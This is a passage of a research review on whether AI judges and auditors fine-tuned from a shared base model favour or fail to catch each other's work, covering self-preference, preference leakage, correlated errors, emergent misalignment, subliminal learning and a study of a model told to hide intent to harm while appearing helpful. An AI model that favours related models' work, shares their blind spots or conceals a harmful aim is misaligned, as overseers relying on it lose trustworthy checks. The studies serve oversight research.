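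Mistral-Small's verdicts improved most, but it almost never identified its own responses before the edit, so there was little recognition to remove. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because these are known to raise a model's perplexity on its own text more than on other text. The synonyms therefore made the response less familiar as well as harder to recognise, and the experiment can't show which change mattered.

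Restyled programs also raise doubt about whether recognition causes the bias. Llama-3.3-70B compared its own programs with GPT-3.5's, before and after an outside model rewrote Llama's programs without changing what they did. In the cases where Llama's own program was wrong, its accuracy as a judge rose from 23% to 55% after the rewriting, so it favoured its own work less. Its accuracy at recognising its own programs stayed at 14%. The samples were small.

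Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style completely by having each judge paraphrase the other model's response in its own words. Both recognition and self-preference went up. With style equal, the judges apparently chose the response whose conclusion they agreed with, and also identified it as their own. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief. Disguising the style therefore can't remove the whole bias, because a judge will still tend to favour an answer it believes.

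Style had a separate effect on the stronger judges. When the researchers attached a judge's own explanation to the other model's correct answer, the three larger models became more likely to switch from their original choice to that answer.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten recent models a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and each model chose the 20 it thought would make the best story. Every model did this 30 times. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

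All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

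In the second experiment, the researchers paired each of the judge's selections with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally when blind to the source. They presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, and it had the same effect whether it was true or false. The real source made a non-significant difference of 0.02 points.

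All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "another" label. Compared with their blind scores, six raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "another" model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another" model's. When the researchers repeated the test on research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the label does not simply make judges more generous.

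These experiments partly support the recognition theory. A model tends to rate text more highly when told that it wrote it, so it might do the same if it worked this out for itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect by measuring how strongly a model associates its own name with good words. That association depended on whether the model had been told which model it was. But neither study shows that judges work out who wrote unlabelled text in ordinary use, and in the blind test by Chae and colleagues, a distinctive pattern of choices produced no self-preference.

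### Would the preference carry over to siblings?

Some self-preference remains after all this. It is small on average, larger in certain strong models and on code, and reversed in some other models. Recognition may contribute to it, but no experiment has separated the effect of recognition from the effects of both familiar wording and shared belief. Causes that don't require recognition have at least as much support, and they have different consequences for an auditor judging a coder's programs.

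Shared belief is the explanation most likely to carry over to an auditor and a coder fine-tuned from one base model, because they may have inherited the same blind spots. An unrelated auditor would have some of them too. Pombal and colleagues found that, for requirements every model's output had failed, judges from five different developers agreed more than chance would predict on which failures to pass. Sharing a base model would make the auditor a worse choice than a model from elsewhere only if it added to these shared errors.

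Each model's wording should be familiar to the other to the extent that fine-tuning leaves their word probabilities alike. A coding model trained to write terse programs and an auditing model trained on accounts may no longer predict each other's output especially well. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, which we would expect from either of these causes.

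The label effect could go the other way. The firm's records would normally name the coder as a program's author, and the auditor would read that as another model's work, a label that lowered most judges' scores. Chae and colleagues did not try a label such as "a model trained from the same base as you", so their results don't show whether a judge would treat a sibling's work as its own or as another model's.

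## How much of the base model survives specialist fine-tuning?

The firm's auditor and coder are more likely to share blind spots, or to pick the same file, if they are still similar after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have similar weights, because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. But a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so weights and behaviour need to be measured separately. Most measurements compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, and few compare two fine-tuned versions directly.

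### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so that a weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain only about 131,000 weights.

Developers also choose what the model learns from. They can use example answers (supervised fine-tuning), reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair.

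Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far each kind of training had moved the weights of several released models. This displacement is the size of the change divided by the size of the original weights, ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the lists of all the weights before and after a stage of training. Shiromani also calculated each update's "leverage", or how many times more it changes the model's next-word probabilities than a random change of the same size.

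| Stage of training | Displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| A long stretch of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning directly from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | roughly 0.0001–0.001 | 378–22,570 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO therefore move the weights very little, but in directions that strongly affect the output. They don't necessarily change the output more in total, because the effect of a small update grows with leverage times the square of the displacement. That product is about 0.12 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0007 for a typical reinforcement learning run. The comparison is rough because the formula is only accurate for small displacements, and 0.15 is not small.

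*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports much smaller weight changes from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning in the same two Qwen models. LoRA seems to reduce the movement further. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning moved the weights about seven times as far as LoRA did. But the full run used a 14-billion-parameter model and the LoRA run a 32-billion-parameter one, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

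The share of weights that fine-tuning changes depends heavily on how large a difference counts as a change. No weight in either of those two runs moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights around it. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts any difference above one millionth, and reports that full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed 15% to 31% of the weights in three base models.

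Rounding also affects how many weights appear unchanged after fine-tuning. Shiromani repeated a published DPO stage at high precision and then rounded the result to the published model's 16-bit format. After rounding, about 48% of the weights were identical to the starting ones, the same share as in the published model. Some reports that reinforcement learning leaves most of a network untouched may partly reflect how developers store the weights.

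There is a little evidence on how such updates compare. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal at every layer, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. If the firm's coder and auditor each moved 0.001 from their base in orthogonal directions, they would be about 0.0014 apart by Pythagoras' theorem. That is somewhat further than each would be from the base, but still extremely close compared with the distance covered in pretraining.

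### Ancestry in the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that anyone who has them can usually tell whether one model descends from another. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured the size of a weight matrix in each layer as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives a profile of weight size from the bottom of the network to the top. They correlated two models' profiles for each of seven types of matrix and averaged the results.

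| Relation | Pairs | Lowest score | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 27 | 0.032 | 0.311 | 0.622 |
| Different sizes in one series | 10 | 0.451 | 0.650 | 0.930 |
| Base model and its descendant | 20 | 0.997 | above 0.99 | 1.000 |

The test separated shared-base pairs from the others perfectly, with no score between 0.930 and 0.997. It was worse at identifying models that share only a maker and a training recipe. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher against Mistral, a model from another company, than Llama 2 7B did against Llama 2 13B. The sample is smaller than the paper's total of over 110 pairs suggests, because that total counts each pair again after the researchers added slight random noise to the weights.

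The test detects that one model's weights derive from another's even when the training data came from elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model fine-tuned on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, and it scored 0.999 against its Qwen base.

All 20 shared-base pairs consist of a parent and a descendant, but the result should extend to siblings. If two profiles each correlate with the same parent at 0.997 or higher, they must correlate with each other at about 0.988 or higher, which is well above 0.930. The firm could therefore check whether an outside supplier's auditor is a sibling of its coder, if the supplier hands over the weights.

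Fine-tuning can change a model even when its score is near 1. The researchers' second measure compares the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, and concentrates on those that match worst. On this measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against its base after fine-tuning on 5,200 example answers, and 0.889 after fine-tuning on 52,000. The score between Qwen3-4B and its reasoning version was only 0.184.

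These low scores are hard to interpret as changes in behaviour. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4-bit numbers reduced its score against the original to 0.357, although compression does not train the model on a new task. The score also rises when the calculation includes more of the better-matching directions. For the model trained on 52,000 examples, it was 0.637 with only the worst-matching direction and 0.979 with the worst 20.

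### Ancestry in the writing

If the supplier keeps the weights secret, the firm can examine only the model's output. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify which model wrote a text, using responses to 799 mostly open-ended prompts. With one model from each of eight families, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On pairs of Llama models, its accuracy was only 61% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

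They then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,200 mathematics examples. They multiplied the learned update by numbers from 0 to 1 to produce versions progressively further from the original. The table gives the range of average accuracy for four kinds of textual evidence, such as formatting and word choice.

| Models to tell apart | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted version and original | 58–60% | 68–70% |
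| Adapted version and next weaker version | 51–53% | 55–57% |

Neighbouring Llama versions were almost impossible to tell apart. This makes it hard to identify the exact author of a text, but it is also evidence that style survives light fine-tuning. The firm's sibling models should be easier to distinguish, because an auditor and a coder would have been trained for different jobs, while the Llama versions differ only in the strength of one update.

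The task also matters. On prompts it had not trained on, the classifier identified the family of 85% to 95% of explanations, stories and pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of summaries of supplied notes. Rewriting and summarising leave the writer fewer choices. The firm's auditor might likewise leave few clues in a report with a fixed format. The experiments also relied on a classifier with labelled examples, so they don't show whether a model can notice a relative's style for itself.

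Related models can also resemble each other in what they write about. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models prompts with almost no content, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, without the usual chat formatting. They collected 16,000 continuations from each model and used one of the 16, GPT-OSS-120B, to label the topics of all the continuations. Relabelling a sample with two outside models gave the same broad pattern.

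OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models favoured literature, Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others. A classifier identified a model's family from a single text 80.4% of the time, but the exact model only 49.6%.

Kwon and Zou compared models by measuring the overlap between their topic distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B, which are probably siblings, scored 0.93. When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half and compared each family's output on the two halves, the overlap averaged about 0.94. The two Qwen models therefore differed about as little as a single family's output differs between two sets of prompts.

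A shared base is probably not the whole explanation, because the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models scored 0.94. Networks of different sizes cannot simply be fine-tuned copies of the same weights, so similar training data is a likelier cause. DeepSeek was an exception, as its two models were much less alike despite having the same number of parameters. Models from one family therefore do not always share the same default topics.

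### What narrow training leaves behind

Fine-tuning can also leave a clear mark of its own. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They fed ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, to each model and to its version before the narrow training, and took the difference between their internal activations. For the baking model, the average difference over the first five tokens corresponded to words such as "Culinary".

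The researchers gave these activation results to an AI agent and let it send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

This method may work much less well on the firm's specialists. The researchers found little or no trace after broad training, the kind that produces a chat model, and weaker traces after training for a realistic field of work. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also reduced the traces. When half of the data was unrelated, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. A coding model trained on only one company's programs might therefore carry more obvious traces than one trained on a wide range of work.

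Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's dispositions far outside that subject. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one subject, such as harmful medical advice, also behaves badly when asked unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews earlier findings that this happens across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a rank-1 LoRA update. Different training sets can produce different kinds of misalignment. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

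Some of a fine-tuned model's behavior may come from what it had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before the model was fine-tuned on harmful data. After ordinary fine-tuning on that data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made it misbehave without any harmful training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

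The effect is also less stable than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the size of the effect depended on seemingly minor features of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples had appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Once the experimenters corrected for length, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back. This makes the size of any single result hard to trust, though it doesn't contradict the finding that the effect occurs in many kinds of model.

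Two siblings at the firm could therefore inherit the same potential for bad behaviour but differ in how much of it their training brings out. If the purchasing agent learns from examples of unscrupulous dealing and the auditor learns from careful accounts, the purchasing agent may become more willing to break rules in general. This is a plausible extension of the results, but none of these experiments compared two siblings with different jobs.

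Traits can also pass between specialists through subliminal learning if the firm trains one on the other's output. Tang and colleagues studied this effect with number sequences. The original theory was that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. But Tang and colleagues found a little transfer even between the Pythia and OLMo architectures, where 14% of students beat every control. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on particular LoRA settings and disappears with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did produce it with full fine-tuning of a small base model, so LoRA isn't necessary, though the effect may be fragile in larger chat models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability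 of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but reports that it was nearly absent in one of the models tested. Tests with number sequences may understate the risk from unrelated teachers, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry traits between architectures.

### Weights, style and first choice

A specialist can retain its base model's weights, style and first choices to different degrees. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-following version scored 0.998 on the test of ancestry, although only the instruction-following version has learned to act as an assistant. Style shows up over many words, whereas a choice between two file names can depend on a single token.

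Suppose the firm's base model, choosing a file to open, gives "notes" a probability of 31% and "report" 30%. A language model computes a score for each option, and the ratio of two options' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. The difference here is ln(31/30), or about 0.033. If fine-tuning raises the score of "report" relative to "notes" by more than that, "report" becomes the first choice.

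Suppose this happens to the auditor, which now gives "notes" 30% and "report" 31%, while the purchasing agent keeps the original probabilities. The two models are still almost identical, and a classifier probably couldn't tell their prose apart. But if each model always takes its most likely option, they now always choose different files, whereas before they always chose the same one.

The result is different if each model samples its answer from its probabilities. The chance that both choose "notes" or both choose "report" is 18.6% before the change (0.31² + 0.30²) and still 18.6% after it (2 × 0.31 × 0.30). So the same small change can eliminate agreement or barely affect it, depending on how the models turn probabilities into answers.

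The size of the base model's preference matters too. If it had given "notes" 80% and "report" 5%, the difference between the scores would have been 2.77, and the same change would not have altered the first choice. A Schelling point is more likely to survive fine-tuning if the base model strongly preferred it and the training was unrelated to that choice. Reasoning before answering adds some risk, because the model must often choose between nearly tied words, and any of those choices could change the rest of its reasoning.

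Models with very different weights can also make the same choice. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models from several families for a metaphor about time. With the usual chat formatting, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without that formatting, the answers varied much more. If the coder and the auditor both chose the river, that alone would be little evidence that they share a base model.

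## Do models recognise or favour work by their relatives?

An auditor that keeps much of the base model's style and knowledge might treat the coder's programs differently from an unrelated model's. It could recognise them, mark them too generously without recognising them, or miss their faults because it would have made the same mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from models that share training data or a product name, and very little from models that share weights. Researchers have repeatedly found that models favour their relatives' work, usually modestly, but have found little sign that they recognise it. For a firm that uses one model to check another, shared mistakes are probably the bigger problem.

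### Can a model pick out a relative's work?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a fine-tuned model can tell a sibling's work from an unrelated model's. In the closest test, *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed models a single answer to a question and asked which product family had written it (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral). The answers included mathematics, programs, summaries and political opinions.

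Models did best at identifying their own family, and many were right over 90% of the time when the answer came from a relative. The researchers' conclusion that models reliably identify their relatives seems too strong, because a model that always named its own family would be right about all of its relatives' answers. The F1 score also penalises false claims, and on mathematics the GPT models scored only 0.37 for their own family. A GPT model that always replied "GPT" would have scored about 0.36 if the nine models in the test supplied equal numbers of answers.

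When asked who wrote a text, the ten models tested by Bai and colleagues usually named GPT or Claude, although they could generally identify their own family. A model's answer about authorship therefore depends heavily on which name it tends to give.

Closely related models sometimes write differently enough to be told apart, since the trained classifiers of Modarres and colleagues separated some pairs well. A model may also mistake a relative's work for its own, as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did with its base model's summaries in G.'s experiment.

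### Preference leakage

Judges can favour a relative's work without being able to identify it. The main evidence is *Preference Leakage* (Li et al.), which tested whether a teacher model favours its own student's work when grading it.

The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each teacher's answers, which gave three students from each base model. Pairs of students from the same base then answered the questions in two public benchmarks, and the teachers of both students judged which answers were better.

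The preference leakage score compares the two teachers' verdicts. For each student, it takes the win rate when the student's own teacher judges, subtracts the average of the student's win rates under both teachers, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50% and its result is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. Gemini's student then wins 60% with Gemini and 40% with GPT-4o, which also gives 20%, so the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, as here, the score equals the gap between a student's win rates under the two teachers.

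| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 hardly disagreed, perhaps because neither favoured its student or because they preferred similar answers. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is biased. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its students most and Llama-3.3 least when measured against the human verdicts.

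The researchers then took the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o and Gemini outputs and varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Who wrote the student's training data? | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts it had trained on | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
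| Another model in the judge's series, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4-turbo judges | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same maker, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5-turbo judges | 2.8% |

The earlier students passed on nearly all of the effect, so the features a judge favours can survive two rounds of training. The drop at the bottom of the table is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were older and weaker judges as well as more distant relatives, and less consistent verdicts could also have lowered the score.

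The training method mattered even more. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers produced the 23.6% score. The score was 5.2% with preference training, where the teacher only chose the better of two existing answers, and −2.7% when the researchers put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt without changing the weights. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from students learning to write like their teacher. The effect also grew with the teacher's share of the training data, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

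Li and colleagues then tested whether the judges recognised their students' answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Given one answer at a time, the three judges were right 41% to 53% of the time. Given a pair, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama-3.3 30%. A small classifier trained on labelled examples identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

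The teachers had therefore left clear marks on their students' writing, and the judges favoured the students without being able to say which answers the students had written. The clearest examples are GPT-4o and Gemini, which had the highest leakage scores but recognised their students' answers at close to chance. Llama-3.3's 30% accuracy is too far below half to be guessing. It could apparently tell the answers apart to some extent, but usually attributed the wrong one to its student.

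Surface features explain part of the preference. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had almost as large an effect. The Llama-3.3 and Gemini score fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%. Preference leakage was stronger for programming and writing than for mathematics, which is a concern for an auditor that reviews code.

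No judge in this study shared base weights with the students, so judge and student were related only through training data. Because the competing students shared a base with each other, nothing they inherited from it could give either an advantage. The study therefore can't show whether an auditor would favour a coder from the same base. It would apply more directly if the firm had trained the coder on the auditor's answers.

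### Family preference when quality is held fixed

A September 2026 study, *Who Judges Matters*, looked for whether judges prefer answers from their own family outside the teacher–student setting. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 series compared answers from all four series. No judge scored its own answers, so the related models were different sizes from the same series, related mainly through their training data.

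The researchers measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same answers, because a judge may prefer its own model's answers simply because they are better. When they checked only whether each judge preferred its own model's answers to everyone else's, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi none, but Qwen's answers were also the best in the group and Yi's were the worst. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges, which is also a lift of 7.6 points.

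Judges from all four families favoured their relatives' answers, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. The effect did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on a sample of the comparisons, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled. The true preference may be larger than 6.7 points, because the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and the study counted all those cases as ties.

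Familiar wording again looks like part of the explanation. The judges typically gave each token of a relative's answer a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Once the researchers accounted for this difference, the association between family and preference fell by 61% but remained statistically significant. They caution that the 61% can't be read as the share of the preference caused by familiar wording, since something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more attractive to the judge.

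Other studies also found that judges favour their own families, but the models that showed this effect varied between studies. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), replacing a Gemini judge with a Claude one slightly lowered the personality-trait ratings of Gemini models and slightly raised those of Claude models.

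The pattern also appears in models that process images. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 such models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model's captions generally scored, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by later LLaVA models. Models built on Qwen language models gave one another 12 adjusted scores, of which 9 were above zero.

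That last result is closer to the firm's situation than most, because two of these models would be siblings if their makers started from the same version of Qwen. But the researchers also suggest other causes, such as reused components for connecting images to text and overlapping fine-tuning data, and their comparison doesn't separate the effects of these from that of shared base weights.

Telling a model that it is dealing with relatives can also affect its answers, even if it would not have recognised them itself. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt labelled the participants as members of the model's own family, the rate was 16.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant.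 Labelling them as GPT models lowered the rate to 6.9%, a significant drop.

Meaningless labels had at least as much effect. When the researchers assigned models to a "blue" group, the rate was 16.4% for wrong answers from blue participants and 4.2% for those from green ones. The family effects were no longer significant when the models reasoned before answering. Telling an auditor that the coder is its relative might therefore work like any other team label, and might have little effect if the auditor reasons first.

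### How shared mistakes defeat a check

Suppose a coder and an auditor are fine-tuned from a base model that learned a wrong rule for rounding sales tax, and neither one's fine-tuning corrected it. The coder writes the wrong rule into a program. The auditor works out what the program should do using the same wrong rule, so it approves the program. This is not collusion, because the auditor would have approved the same program from an unrelated model. Hiding the author's name would therefore not prevent the mistake.

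Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Models with the same architecture share a network design but do not necessarily share weights.

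One pair of models in the study probably had related weights. A Llama 3.2 model that handles images, built on a text-only Llama model, gave the same wrong answer as the text-only Llama-3.1-70B in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. The firm's coder and auditor may also share errors, though training a model to handle images may disturb its textual knowledge less than training it to code or audit would. Another pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched in 99.87% of such cases despite having no publicly stated relationship.

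Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how such similarity affects judges. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they answered independently, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time instead, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers calculate the observed agreement from the probabilities that the models give each option, so two models that are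 both nearly split between the same two options count as partly agreeing.

Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

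Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it can arise without any preference for similar models. A judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with its own, so a model that shares its errors will get undeserved marks. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when judges graded multiple-choice answers, where the judge simply marked an answer correct if it matched its own.

### Would an unrelated auditor do better?

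An unrelated auditor may share fewer of the coder's mistakes, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

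Suppose the coder and the auditor each accept 20% of false claims about what a program does, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). An unrelated auditor with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.26 would reduce this only to 8.2%. An auditor that accepts just 10% of false claims would reduce it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. The auditor's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it is related to the coder.

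The study measured those correlations on 15 open models, within and across families. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to predict whether a claim was true. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so cross-family pairs shared errors slightly more often. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

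Siblings could be much more alike than the models in these families, which are product series. If the errors of the firm's two specialists had a correlation of 0.9, both would accept 18.4% of false claims. The auditor would then catch only about one in twelve of the false claims that the coder accepts. There appears to be no published measurement of this correlation for siblings with different jobs, so the firm would have to test its own models.

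An auditor from the same family as the judge can still be better than none. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a misleading appeal to authority reduced the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-72B judge to 66.5%. Adding an auditor from the same family raised it to 74.0%, but a setup with a judge from another family did better on three of the four kinds of bias tested.

Even models from separate companies are far from independent as auditors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But Gorbett and colleagues also cite work by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar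 mistakes, even across developers, as did Kim and colleagues.

The firm could find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as the auditor and coder would if they had learned the same wrong tax rule.

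### When kinship helps the checker

Being related could also make a model better at detecting its relatives' hidden aims. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used a secret instruction to tell the chat model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that it wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and should therefore act helpful and honest. The model then answered everyday moral questions, and Amram removed any answers that revealed the secret.

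Amram measured the probability the base model assigned to each answer after a description of an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user, and again after a neutral description. He didn't ask the model for an opinion. If an answer was more probable after the description of the harmful assistant, that counted as evidence of the secret instruction. One answer provides very little evidence, so he added up the results for 30 answers.

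Amram measured success by the probability that a set of answers from the secretly harmful model would look more suspicious than a set from the ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. Olmo's own base model scored 0.94, and the base model of another family, Qwen2.5, scored 0.82. When he asked models directly which instruction had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the Olmo chat model that wrote them scored 0.36.

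It is uncertain whether a related base model detects the secret better than an unrelated one. The related model did at least as well, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap between the two scores could be due to chance. When the Qwen chat model wrote the answers, Olmo's base model detected the secret about as well as Qwen's own. Reading a base model's probabilities instead of asking a chat model improved detection more than using a related base model did. The chat model that wrote the answers failed to detect the secret when asked, although its own probabilities separated the two sets of answers very well.

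The firm could inspect the coder's output this way with the base model it already has. It would need to guess what the coder might be hiding, because the method only compares descriptions written in advance. Amram also put the intentions in a prompt, whereas a specialist might acquire them through training. When he fine-tuned new chat models on the secretly harmful model's answers, the base model could still tell their output from that of models trained on ordinary answers, with a score of 0.94. But the models trained on the harmful model's answers behaved no worse than the others, so the test detected a trace of the original instruction, not a harmful disposition.

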